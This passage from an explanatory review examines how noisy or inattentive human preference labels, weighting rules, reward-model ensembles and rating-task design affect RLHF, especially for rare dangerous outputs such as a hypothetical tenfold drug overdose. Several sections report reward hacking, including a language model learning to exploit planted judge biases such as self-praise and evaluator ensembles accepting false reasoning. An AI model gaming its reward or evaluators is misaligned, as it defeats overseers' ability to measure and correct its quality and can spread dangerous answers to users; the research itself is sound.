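| Dropping pairs with low stated confidence | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Most of the gain came from changing or dropping labels. Weighting by agreement helped a little once the labels were better, but used alone it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on two of the three scores. The new labels also reduced the amount of data, because the share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2.

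*RE-PO* reports larger gains on the same MultiPref data from estimating each rater's reliability separately. Length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for one model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for another.

These results are encouraging for ordinary disagreement, but agreement is a poor guide to hidden flaws. In the earlier case of five raters who each notice a dangerous error 30% of the time, the safe answer gets only 16% of the labels after majority voting. Weighting by agreement adds slightly to the harm from majority voting, lowering the safe answer's share to 14%, because the pairs on which everyone missed the error get the highest weight.

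In MultiPref, the people with the lowest reliability scores were mostly those who had rated very few pairs, which made their scores unstable. A specialist, such as a pharmacist hired to rate only the 20 dangerous pairs, could have an unstable score for the same reason.

### Weights learned from trusted labels

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, published in October 2026, don't estimate reliability at all. They start from a small "target" set of comparisons that they trust and look for the weights that make a reward model do best on it:

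1. Give every training label a weight of 1 and train the reward model for a while.
2. Calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the loss on the target set.
3. Raise the weights that would have reduced that loss and lower the others, though never below zero.
4. Continue training with the new weights, and repeat.

The main training data were 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena. The researchers also used 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, and labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with the human labels 68% of the time. Most of the reward models were small, with half a billion parameters.

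Unusually, Driss and colleagues tested the reward models on specialised material. Their "Expert" set contains demanding, domain-specific prompts, which make up about 5.5% of Arena's data. Their STEM set contains mathematics, science and coding comparisons labelled by qualified people or automatic checks. The STEM set is out of distribution for a model trained on Arena votes.

On STEM, weighting reduced the average log loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Giving every answer a 50% chance yields a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model was barely better than guessing. The geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the correct answer rose from 52% to 57%. On the Expert set, weighting reduced the loss at every size of training set. It also undid most of the harm from adding bot labels. Adding 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human labels made the reward model worse without weighting but better with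 it.

This is the best evidence that weights can improve a reward model on an uncommon kind of output, but the improvement depends on having trusted labels of that kind. The Expert target set had 3,000 comparisons and the STEM set had 6,796. In one experiment the researchers set aside only 250 STEM pairs as the target, but they trained directly on at least 1,400 others. These results don't show what 20 pairs could do.

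The method also needs accurate labels in the target set. Arena's ordinary users labelled the Expert set, and the filter that created it selected for demanding prompts, not careful voters. If those voters favour fluent answers on difficult questions, the method will give more weight to other labels that favour fluency, and the loss on the Expert test will still fall.

Selecting which labels to keep can even introduce a default. Driss and colleagues compared their method with three others that keep only the labels with the highest estimated value. When those three methods kept a small share of the data, the remaining labels tended to favour longer answers and the loss rose sharply. The researchers think the loss rose because the reward models had learned to use length as a shortcut.

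### What wrong labels do when nobody corrects them

Two other studies from 2026 used no weights, but they help separate the effects of different kinds of error. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used those scores to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained smaller reward models on the labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they used the smaller models to choose the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers, a method called best-of-N selection. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels contradicted the large model.

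The best true reward the researchers could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, with or without the noise. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 labels to 300,000 would increase the gain by only 40%.

Otherwise perfect raters would have an error rate of 33.6% if they flipped a coin on two-thirds of pairs. The noise in this study was much milder. Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the errors fell mainly on pairs of similar quality, whereas inattentive raters also get the obvious pairs wrong. The errors in the study also had exactly the form that the reward model's training assumes.

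Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped labels in Anthropic-HH before training reward models on it. Swapping 10% of them at random lowered accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the two answers' scores was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of labels were swapped for a small model, and when 33% were swapped for a larger one.

The reward models also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. This may be because a model needs more good labels to learn a subtle quality than to learn that people like long answers. If so, random errors by raters can give the reward model a systematic bias toward long answers.

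Which labels were wrong also mattered. Swapping 30% of labels at random changed the smaller model's preference on 20% of test pairs, compared with training on the original labels. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences changed 23%, and swapping the 30% with the smallest differences changed 40%. Aouad and colleagues' errors were also concentrated on close pairs, but they were random, whereas Wu reversed every label among the closest pairs. The model therefore trained on thousands of close pairs that were all labeled the wrong way, which is much closer to a shared default.

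### A better average and a worse rare category

A developer who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss a drop in accuracy on a rare category. Suppose a test set has the same mix as the running example, 980 ordinary pairs and 20 dangerous ones, with expert-checked answers. Suppose also that a new weighting rule makes the reward model slightly better on the ordinary pairs and much worse on the dangerous ones.

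| Reward model | Ordinary pairs correct | Dangerous pairs correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 735 of 980 (75%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 74.7% |
| Weighted | 755 of 980 (77%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 76.1% |

Overall accuracy rises by 1.4 points while accuracy on the dangerous pairs halves. Even if the reward model went from getting all 20 dangerous pairs right to getting them all wrong, an improvement of just over two points on the ordinary pairs would keep overall accuracy from falling. Gains of about this size are common in the tests by Huang and colleagues, who report a single score for all prompts.

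Consistency weights carry the same risk. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests giving less weight to inconsistent raters and items, but warns that filtering them out can discard valid information along with the noise. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the less consistent raters, 18.6% of majority verdicts about harm changed.

Measuring accuracy on the rare category separately takes more test pairs than most developers will have. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 pairs and 2 points with 547, the size of the Expert test set.

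### How a rare error becomes common

A reward model that misjudges only 2% of pairs can still cause problems, because training moves the language model towards whatever scores highest rather than sampling evenly from its outputs. Kinds of answer that the reward model overrates therefore become more common. Underrating a kind of answer makes it rarer, which loses good answers but doesn't spread bad ones. When the score keeps rising but the quality it was meant to measure does not, researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimization.

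Suppose a language model gives the tenfold overdose in 1% of its answers to dosing questions, and all its other answers are safe and equally good. The developer has discounted the 20 ratings so heavily that the overdose's score comes from extrapolation, and it is 1.0 higher than the score of a safe answer. Under the formula used earlier, training multiplies the odds of the overdose by e^(1/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting.

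| Penalty strength (τ) | Share of dangerous answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

The reward model is the same in every row. Its accuracy on the original 1,000 pairs wouldn't change either, because only 20 of those pairs are dangerous.

Reward models may exaggerate a default before this process starts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined surface features such as length, structure and jargon. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained models and −0.12 with human choices.

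In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers built a known bias into an AI judge, such as a preference for certain words or for answers that praise themselves, and trained a language model on the judge's scores. The language model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, and never found it in the other two. When it learned to praise its own answers, it did worse on the task it was being trained for than a model trained without the bias, scoring 23.7 instead of 33.3 on one dataset and 36.1 instead of 47.4 on the other.

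The reward model's own scores don't show that its training labels were corrupted. Wu used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels were swapped, which leaves no information in them, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, but their scores still rose as the number of candidates grew. Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the original human labels, so this test could not detect a default that those labels already contained.

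Rare outputs may also support less optimization than common ones. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K limits how far the language model may move, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 980 relevant comparisons (pM = 980), the logarithm is 7.6, and with 20 it is 3.7. A developer who sets K at 7.6 to suit common prompts would therefore be pushing about twice as far as the labels can support on the rare ones. This goes beyond the theorem, which gives every prompt the same p, and it ignores anything the reward model learns about rare answers from common ones.

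### What an ensemble can reveal

The usual defence is to train several reward models and compare their scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists the main ways to combine them, which are to take the average, to take the lowest score, or to take the average and subtract a penalty where the models disagree. All of them add to the cost of training or running the system. The last can be written as

penalised score = average score − k × standard deviation of the scores,

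where k sets the developer's caution. (Penalising a large spread in the two-threshold reward model works in a similar way.)

Disagreement tends to be high where labels are scarce, so the penalty discourages the language model from producing rare outputs that happen to have high scores. It also discourages good rare outputs. If the reward models disagree equally about the safe answer and the dangerous one, the penalty lowers both scores by the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

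Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out exactly what disagreement measures. Suppose that each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own, and that these parts are independent. For J models,

variance of the average's error = shared variance + own variance / J

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1) / J.

The second line omits the shared variance. If both variances are 1, going from five models to 50 reduces the error variance of the average only from 1.2 to 1.02, while the disagreement rises from 0.8 to 0.98. The paper also uses the error variance to bound how much best-of-N selection can be expected to overstate quality. With 64 candidates, and ignoring any error that is constant for the prompt, the bound falls from 3.2 to 2.9 as the ensemble grows. With no shared error, it would fall from 1.3 to 0.4.

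No analysis of the scores can supply the missing information, because the scores would be the same if every output were better than assumed by some amount and every model's error were lower by that same amount. Afrin and Shihab conclude that a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble or further assumptions.

When inattentive raters share a default, such as choosing the more fluent answer, reward models trained on their labels share the same error. Suppose five reward models each learn from a random resample of labels on 2,000 dangerous pairs, and 60% of the raters don't read the answers and mostly choose the fluent one. Each model will estimate a reward gap near −0.08, with a standard deviation of about 0.045 across models. The true gap is 2.20, so the shared error is about 50 times as large as the disagreement. With only 20 pairs, the standard deviation would be about 0.45, and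 the penalty for disagreement would be ten times as large. Collecting more labels from the same raters would therefore remove most of the penalty's protection without reducing the shared error.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure in an experiment that trained a language model on mathematics problems with several AI evaluators instead of one. The reward was smoother, but after an initial improvement, the share of correct answers fell while the reward kept rising. The language model had learned patterns of false reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

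*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a language model close to its starting point while it learns from a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking once the model starts learning from its own new outputs. Developers often assume that this safeguard makes later training safer. The paper, which used an ensemble of three copies of one small model, attributes the increase to errors on out-of-distribution outputs.

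Afrin and Shihab cite evidence that ensembles help more when their members already differ before reward-model training, though the members still share some errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines disagreement between models with disagreement between annotators, but its three annotators are simulated. Neither kind of variety helps if every model is trained on ratings from people who skim the same pairs in the same way.

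Outside evidence can also mislead. If a developer checks an ensemble against a single stronger judge, they can't distinguish the judge's random errors from an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two references whose errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, such as an automatic check and a separate judge. Two panels of raters who both favour fluency would not qualify, because they share a bias.

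### Real inattention, rare outputs and weighting together

No published experiment seems to have tested a weighting rule on ratings of a rare kind of output from raters known to be inattentive.

| Study | Source of bad labels | Do the errors depend on the output? | Separate test on rare or out-of-distribution outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Real human disagreement | Possibly, but the method gives each rater fixed error rates | No, two general tests |
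| Driss and colleagues | Human votes, flagged bots and AI labels | Probably, but not measured | Yes, Expert and STEM |
| Aouad and colleagues | Synthetic | Only through the reward gap | No |
| Wu | Synthetic swaps | In two conditions, by how close the pair was | No |

Driss and colleagues come closest, but they had thousands of target labels and no record of whether Arena's voters had read the answers. In a separate experiment, Wu had 50 real people compare pairs of AI answers. When a later page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, they failed to object 91% of the time. This suggests they had a weak grasp of why they had chosen as they did, but it doesn't measure how carefully they chose, and Wu didn't train a reward model on their choices.

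The experiments support two practical claims. Reliability estimates can modestly improve average results when real people disagree, and learned weights can improve a reward model on a specialised subject when the developer has plenty of trusted labels for it. The claim that agreement weights suppress the few raters who notice a hidden flaw rests on arithmetic. The claim that an ensemble won't reveal a shared default rests on Afrin and Shihab's proof, and the mathematics experiment, which used AI models as evaluators, supports it. The evidence that training spreads an overrated kind of answer comes from biases that researchers planted in a judge, not from biases that tired raters left in the data.

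## How can ratings of rare outputs be collected so that they need less discounting?

Changing the rating task can improve the labels themselves, whereas weighting can only adjust how much existing labels count. The best evidence on changing the task for rare items comes from a 2026 field experiment. Epping and colleagues changed the feedback and the answer format on a medical labelling platform, then tracked the effects through to an image classifier.

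### The DiagnosUs experiment

On DiagnosUs, people label medical and scientific data in contests for small prizes. The 290 participants judged whether images showed cancerous white blood cells. Each judged at least 200 images, and the top twelve in each contest won between $1 and $30. A third of the images were gold questions. Participants saw the correct answer after each one, and only gold questions counted towards the prizes. The other two-thirds came without feedback and stood in for the images a company would want to label. In every condition, 20% of those images showed cancerous cells.

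The researchers divided participants into four groups of 67 to 75 people. The groups differed in whether cancerous cells made up 20% or 50% of the gold questions, and in whether participants gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability on a slider. A quadratic scoring rule rewarded slider users for reporting their true beliefs. In a simple version, the score is 1 − (reported probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a cancerous cell and 0 for a healthy one. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance of cancer can expect 0.79 points for reporting 30% and 0.70 for reporting 0%.

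When 20% of the gold questions showed cancerous cells, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. When half did, individuals missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer together. The images without feedback were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what individuals had learned to expect from the gold questions.

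Once the researchers combined nine people's answers, averaging probabilities missed far fewer cancerous cells than averaging yes-or-no answers, when 20% of the gold questions showed cancerous cells. In the yes-or-no format, someone who thinks a cell has a 45% chance of being cancerous has to answer "no", so their doubt isn't recorded.

The researchers also used the gold questions to recalibrate the probabilities with the formula

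log odds of corrected probability = α × log odds of reported probability + β.

β shifts every answer up or down, and α stretches or compresses the differences between answers. The researchers chose the values that best fitted the known answers. For example, if α were 2 and β were 1.5, a reported 40% would become 67% and a reported 10% would become 5%.

Recalibrating each person separately made the misses worse. Recalibrating the nine-person averages as well then removed most of them.

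| Labels, when 20% of gold questions were cancerous | Cancerous cells missed |
|---|---|
| One person | 35–40% |
| Average of nine yes-or-no answers | 28% |
| One person, recalibrated individually | 58% |
| Average of nine individually recalibrated people | About 55% |
| The same average, recalibrated again | About 9% |

False alarms stayed near 3% after the final step. A likely explanation is that a well-calibrated person who is unsure about a cell will usually give it less than a 50% chance of being cancerous, because most cells are healthy. Nine people's suspicions are stronger evidence than one person's, but a plain average doesn't reflect this. After individual recalibration, about 75% of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were cancerous. The second recalibration moved many of them above 50%. The researchers did not try this second step on the raw probabilities, so the experiment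 doesn't show whether the first, harmful step was necessary.

They then trained an image classifier on each set of labels and tested it on held-out images with known answers. Each classifier's errors largely matched those in its training labels, although the one trained on averaged yes-or-no answers missed slightly fewer cancerous cells (24%) than its labels did (28%). When 20% of the gold questions showed cancerous cells, the classifier trained on the twice-recalibrated labels missed the fewest. In every condition, however, the classifier's probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels it was trained on.

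### From blood cells to text

A developer can change the mix of gold questions for text just as easily. In the running example, a balanced set of 50 gold questions would contain 25 dangerous pairs instead of about one. The rater learns that such errors occur, and the developer gets enough answers to estimate accuracy on them. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set, with rare cases at their natural frequency, to measure performance. The dangerous pairs also need to vary, or raters may learn to look only for tenfold doses.

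When the target is very rare, reducing misses can leave raters with more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose raters achieved the experiment's best error rates, 9% misses and 3% false alarms, on the 1,000 pairs. They would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous pairs but also 29 of the 980 ordinary ones. The flags would be a good way to choose pairs for expert review, but most would be wrong as training labels.

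Recalibration is harder to transfer to comparison labels, which combine accuracy, tone and everything else into a single choice, whereas the participants answered one question about every image. A developer would have to ask raters separately whether an answer contains a dangerous error. Even then, raters who underestimate the risk of overdoses may overestimate some other risk, and one pair of values for α and β can't correct both. Recalibration also can't add information that the ratings lack, such as which answers had an error in the fourth paragraph if nobody read it.

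The bias may even run in the other direction for text. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, describe earlier research in which people judged scientific proposals without feedback. As unethical proposals became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous ones unethical. In Lyu and colleagues' own experiments with blood cells, rarity made people more reluctant to report cancer when they got feedback after each answer, but had no significant effect when they didn't. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports the same pattern for skin lesions, and that the reluctance carried over into the next block of images.

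Gold questions at the natural frequency might therefore teach raters to overlook rare errors. Feedback can also overcorrect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people report too many cancers.

### Paying for attention

Feedback gives raters no financial reason to spend five minutes on a baffling pair. *How Humans Help LLMs* treats attention as something that a developer wants to buy but can't observe. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that each rater chooses the attention rate a that maximises the value of the pay minus the cost of the effort. The developer sees only whether each of n checked labels passes a test, such as agreement with an expert or with the rater's own earlier answer. As in the earlier formulas for those checks, a label passes with probability

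0.5 + 0.5 × a × c.

Here c measures how informative the result is about attention. The formula also works for gold questions, with c = 2p − 1 if careful raters have accuracy p. On the dangerous pairs, c is 0.8 for gold questions and 0.64 for agreement with an expert.

The developer can pay a fixed bonus to raters who pass enough checks, or pay in proportion to the share they pass. Suppose raising attention by ten percentage points takes effort worth $1 to a rater. If c is 1, the pass rate rises by five points, so proportional pay has to rise by 20 cents per point to cover the effort. If c is 0.5, the pass rate rises by only 2.5 points, so pay has to rise by 40 cents per point. Luck then affects pay twice as much, and raters who dislike risk will want compensation for that.

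Liu, Wang and colleagues compare each contract with an ideal one in which the developer can observe attention directly. The developer's loss shrinks in proportion to

1 / (I × n) with proportional pay, and

1 / √(I × n × log n) with a bonus,

where I = c² / (1 − c²a²) is the Fisher information that one check carries about attention. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the first loss to 25% of its size and the second to about 44%. A bonus does worse because raters can reduce their effort until they are just likely enough to pass. No other contract can make the loss shrink at a faster rate than proportional pay does.

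The choice of what to check can matter more than the contract. At an attention rate of 0.8, comparing a rater with an expert on a dangerous pair gives an I of 0.56. On a pair where careful raters and the expert would each choose the better answer only 60% of the time, I falls to 0.0016, and proportional pay requires about 350 times as many checks to get the same result.

These results assume that raters dislike risk, that each additional unit of attention takes at least as much effort as the one before, and that the developer can predict how raters will respond to a contract. (If raters don't mind risk, proportional pay achieves the ideal result with any number of checks.) The results also assume that inattentive raters choose either output with equal probability and that each rater has the same attention rate on every pair.

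The last assumption is the most serious problem for rare outputs. Suppose a rater reads all 980 ordinary pairs but flips a coin on the 20 dangerous ones, which take ten times as long to read. This saves 17% of the reading time. If the developer checks consistency by repeating randomly chosen pairs, and careful raters never change their minds, the share of matching answers falls only from 100% to 99%. Under the contract, raters therefore gain by skipping the pairs that matter most. If half the repeated pairs were dangerous, the share of matching answers would fall to 75%. But a rater who always chose the more fluent answer would still match every time, so checks on dangerous pairs need to use pairs whose correct answers are already known.

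In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude that good gold questions have answers that are certain and look like the rest of the work. They suggest using the pairs a reward model is most confident about. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with people on more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

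They also tested two kinds of gold question on 90 people. One kind came from this selection method, and the other contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Raters who answered every gold question correctly were more accurate on other pairs, and the difference was larger with the first kind. This suggests realistic gold questions are better at identifying careful raters, but it doesn't establish that they make anyone more careful.

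Choosing gold questions by a reward model's confidence would be risky for rare outputs. The method would mostly pick common pairs, and if the model had learned to favour fluent answers, it could choose a dangerous answer with high confidence and penalise every rater who caught the error. An expert should therefore set the correct answers for gold pairs that include a dangerous output. The developer should also include safe medical pairs, so that raters can't tell from the subject that a pair is a test.

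### Dividing a budget between common and rare outputs

With a fixed budget, every extra label on a rare output means fewer labels on common ones. For each kind of output, suppose the developer wants to estimate one reward gap from n independent labels. The squared error of the estimate is roughly the variance per label divided by n, and the developer multiplies this by the importance of the error. The total is lowest when another dollar would reduce it by the same amount for every kind, which gives

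n proportional to √(importance × variance / cost).

The square root means that an output has to be four times as important to justify twice as many labels.

Suppose that dangerous pairs make up 2% of use, but an error on one is 49 times as bad as an error on an ordinary pair. The two categories are then equally important (0.02 × 49 = 0.98 × 1). Suppose also that a label on an ordinary pair costs $1 and has a variance of 5, while a label on a dangerous pair costs $4 and has a variance of 20. The higher cost and higher variance cancel out, so each category should get the same number of labels. If 1,000 pairs were labeled in proportion to use, the 980 ordinary labels and 20 dangerous ones would cost $1,060. Spending the same amount on 212 labels of each kind would reduce the total weighted error by almost 90%.

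That calculation treats all ordinary pairs as having one reward gap. If they consist of 49 equally common kinds with separate gaps, the formula gives about 14 labels to each ordinary kind and 96 to the dangerous one. The split depends on how much the reward model can learn about one kind from another, but 20 labels for the dangerous kind are too few in both calculations.

The developer can also spend money on better labels instead of more labels. When careful raters would split almost evenly, a label's information is proportional to the square of the attention rate, so raising that rate from 0.4 to 0.8 makes each label four times as informative. If a careless label costs $1, a more careful one is therefore worth up to $4, including the cost of longer reading time, bonuses and gold questions. On the dangerous pairs the limit is about $6, because random answers lose more information when careful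 raters would mostly agree.

Making raters perfectly attentive gives a smaller gain. Raising attention from 0.8 to 1 multiplies a label's value by about 1.6 for pairs near a tie and about 2.6 for the dangerous pairs.

These ceilings apply only if inattentive raters choose at random. A developer who suspects that they favour fluent answers should pay to change how people rate before buying more ratings.

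### Abstaining and reporting confidence

Raters may have no opinion about a pair, or know they can't judge it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes labels as ranging from strong evidence of a preference to no evidence, but a forced choice records them all the same way. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets seldom let people express indifference.

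*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a more flexible format in which raters could choose either answer, "Tie", or "Both bad / cannot judge". They were told to put correctness first and to consider length and fluency only when the answers were otherwise tied. Separating ties from abstentions is useful because a tie is evidence of a small reward gap and an abstention isn't. But "Both bad / cannot judge" combines two judgements, so a rater who knows that both answers are dangerous would choose the same label as one who doesn't understand either.

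Abstaining can make the data worse if the most careful raters are the ones who abstain. In the earlier example with 100 raters, half of the 40 attentive ones skipped a dangerous pair, and the safe answer's share fell from 66% to 60%. The developer could repair this by sending each skipped rating to a specialist. If specialists chose the safe answer 95% of the time, its share would rise to 67%. If the inattentive raters favoured fluency, adding the specialists' ratings would raise the safe answer's share from 37.5% to 49%, so a majority would still favour the unsafe answer.

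Paying raters to abstain removes some random labels but also weakens the incentive to read. If skipping pays nothing, a rater who has spent five minutes on a confusing pair has a reason to guess. If it pays as much as an ordinary label, raters can earn money by skipping everything. Suppose a gold question pays $1 for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one and 60 cents for abstaining. A rater who guesses at random expects 50 cents, so abstaining is better than guessing. But a careful rater with 90% accuracy expects 90 cents, only 30 cents more than someone who skips every question. If abstaining weren't an option, the careful rater would expect 40 cents more than someone who guesses.

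Asking raters how confident they are keeps more information than letting them abstain. The DiagnosUs experiment is good evidence for collecting confidence reports, at least when several people judge each item and are rewarded for honest probabilities using gold questions. But people can be confident when they're wrong. In *You shall not pass*, people checked whether two faces matched, as in an ID check. When mismatches were rare, they made more errors on them with comparatively high confidence. Weighting confident labels more heavily could therefore give more weight to people who missed a rare flaw.

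### More time and more expertise

Evidence is mixed on whether giving people more time helps. Caruso and colleagues cite research in which forced delays reduced the bias against reporting rare targets, but slowing people down failed in Wolfe and colleagues' earlier tests. Inattentive raters can also wait out a minimum reading time without reading. Their response times then look like those of careful raters, and the developer loses one of the few signs of inattention. Removing a quota or paying for longer reading would avoid this problem, although raters could still leave a pair open without looking at it.

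Specialists are more likely to help when raters lack knowledge. Lyu and colleagues compared 25 novices who received training with 21 medical specialists, mostly laboratory technologists, who didn't. The specialists classified 79.7% of blood cells correctly, compared with 67.7% for the novices. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report cancer when it was rare. The shift was smaller among specialists, but it appeared even in those who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year.

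Specialists can also bring their own biases. Those who started without feedback were already reluctant to report cancer when half of the cells were cancerous. Lyu and colleagues suggest that they may have been used to settings where cancer is rarer. In preference data, a pharmacist might favour technical wording that most users would find confusing. The developer could ask the pharmacist only about safety and ask other raters about style.

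A specialist can be worth more than the fourfold ceiling suggests. If ordinary raters notice a hidden flaw 30% of the time and a specialist notices it 80% of the time, the specialist will usually catch a flaw that a majority vote of ordinary raters would usually miss, however many of them vote. However, a developer who hires only one or two specialists cannot average out their individual mistakes.

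### Tools that point out possible flaws

An AI tool can find the dosage in a long answer and look up the recommended range, which makes careful rating easier. But raters may adopt the tool's mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people may always defer to an assistant that gives them an answer with a persuasive explanation.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote.

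The researchers then gave people only the 280 sentences the AI checker was least confident about. People were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so combining the two raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. In ten more experiments, the researchers varied what the checker showed people. Showing its verdicts, explanations and confidence made people rely on it too much. Showing only search results and relevant quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this kind of help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

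For the dangerous pairs, a similar tool could show the dose in each answer beside a passage from a medical reference, without indicating which answer is better. The rater would still have to compare the answers, but wouldn't have to search for the information. Errors that the tool can't look up are much harder to handle.

Sending people only the uncertain cases would be more dangerous. The reported accuracies imply that the AI checker made about 236 errors, only about 111 of them among the 280 sentences it was uncertain about. It was confident about the other 125, so people would not review them and the combined system would keep those errors. If a checker confidently accepted tenfold overdoses, for example, raters would never see them. A developer would also need to send people some of the confident cases, chosen at random or from categories where errors are serious.

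A helpful tool may stop helping over time. As Jain and colleagues' raters gained practice, the evidence-only version stopped improving their accuracy, and leading versions made it worse. A developer can watch for this by withholding the tool on a random share of gold questions and including other gold questions on which the tool is known to be wrong. If raters do well without the tool but repeat its errors when they have it, five agreeing labels may reflect the tool's answer rather than five human judgments.
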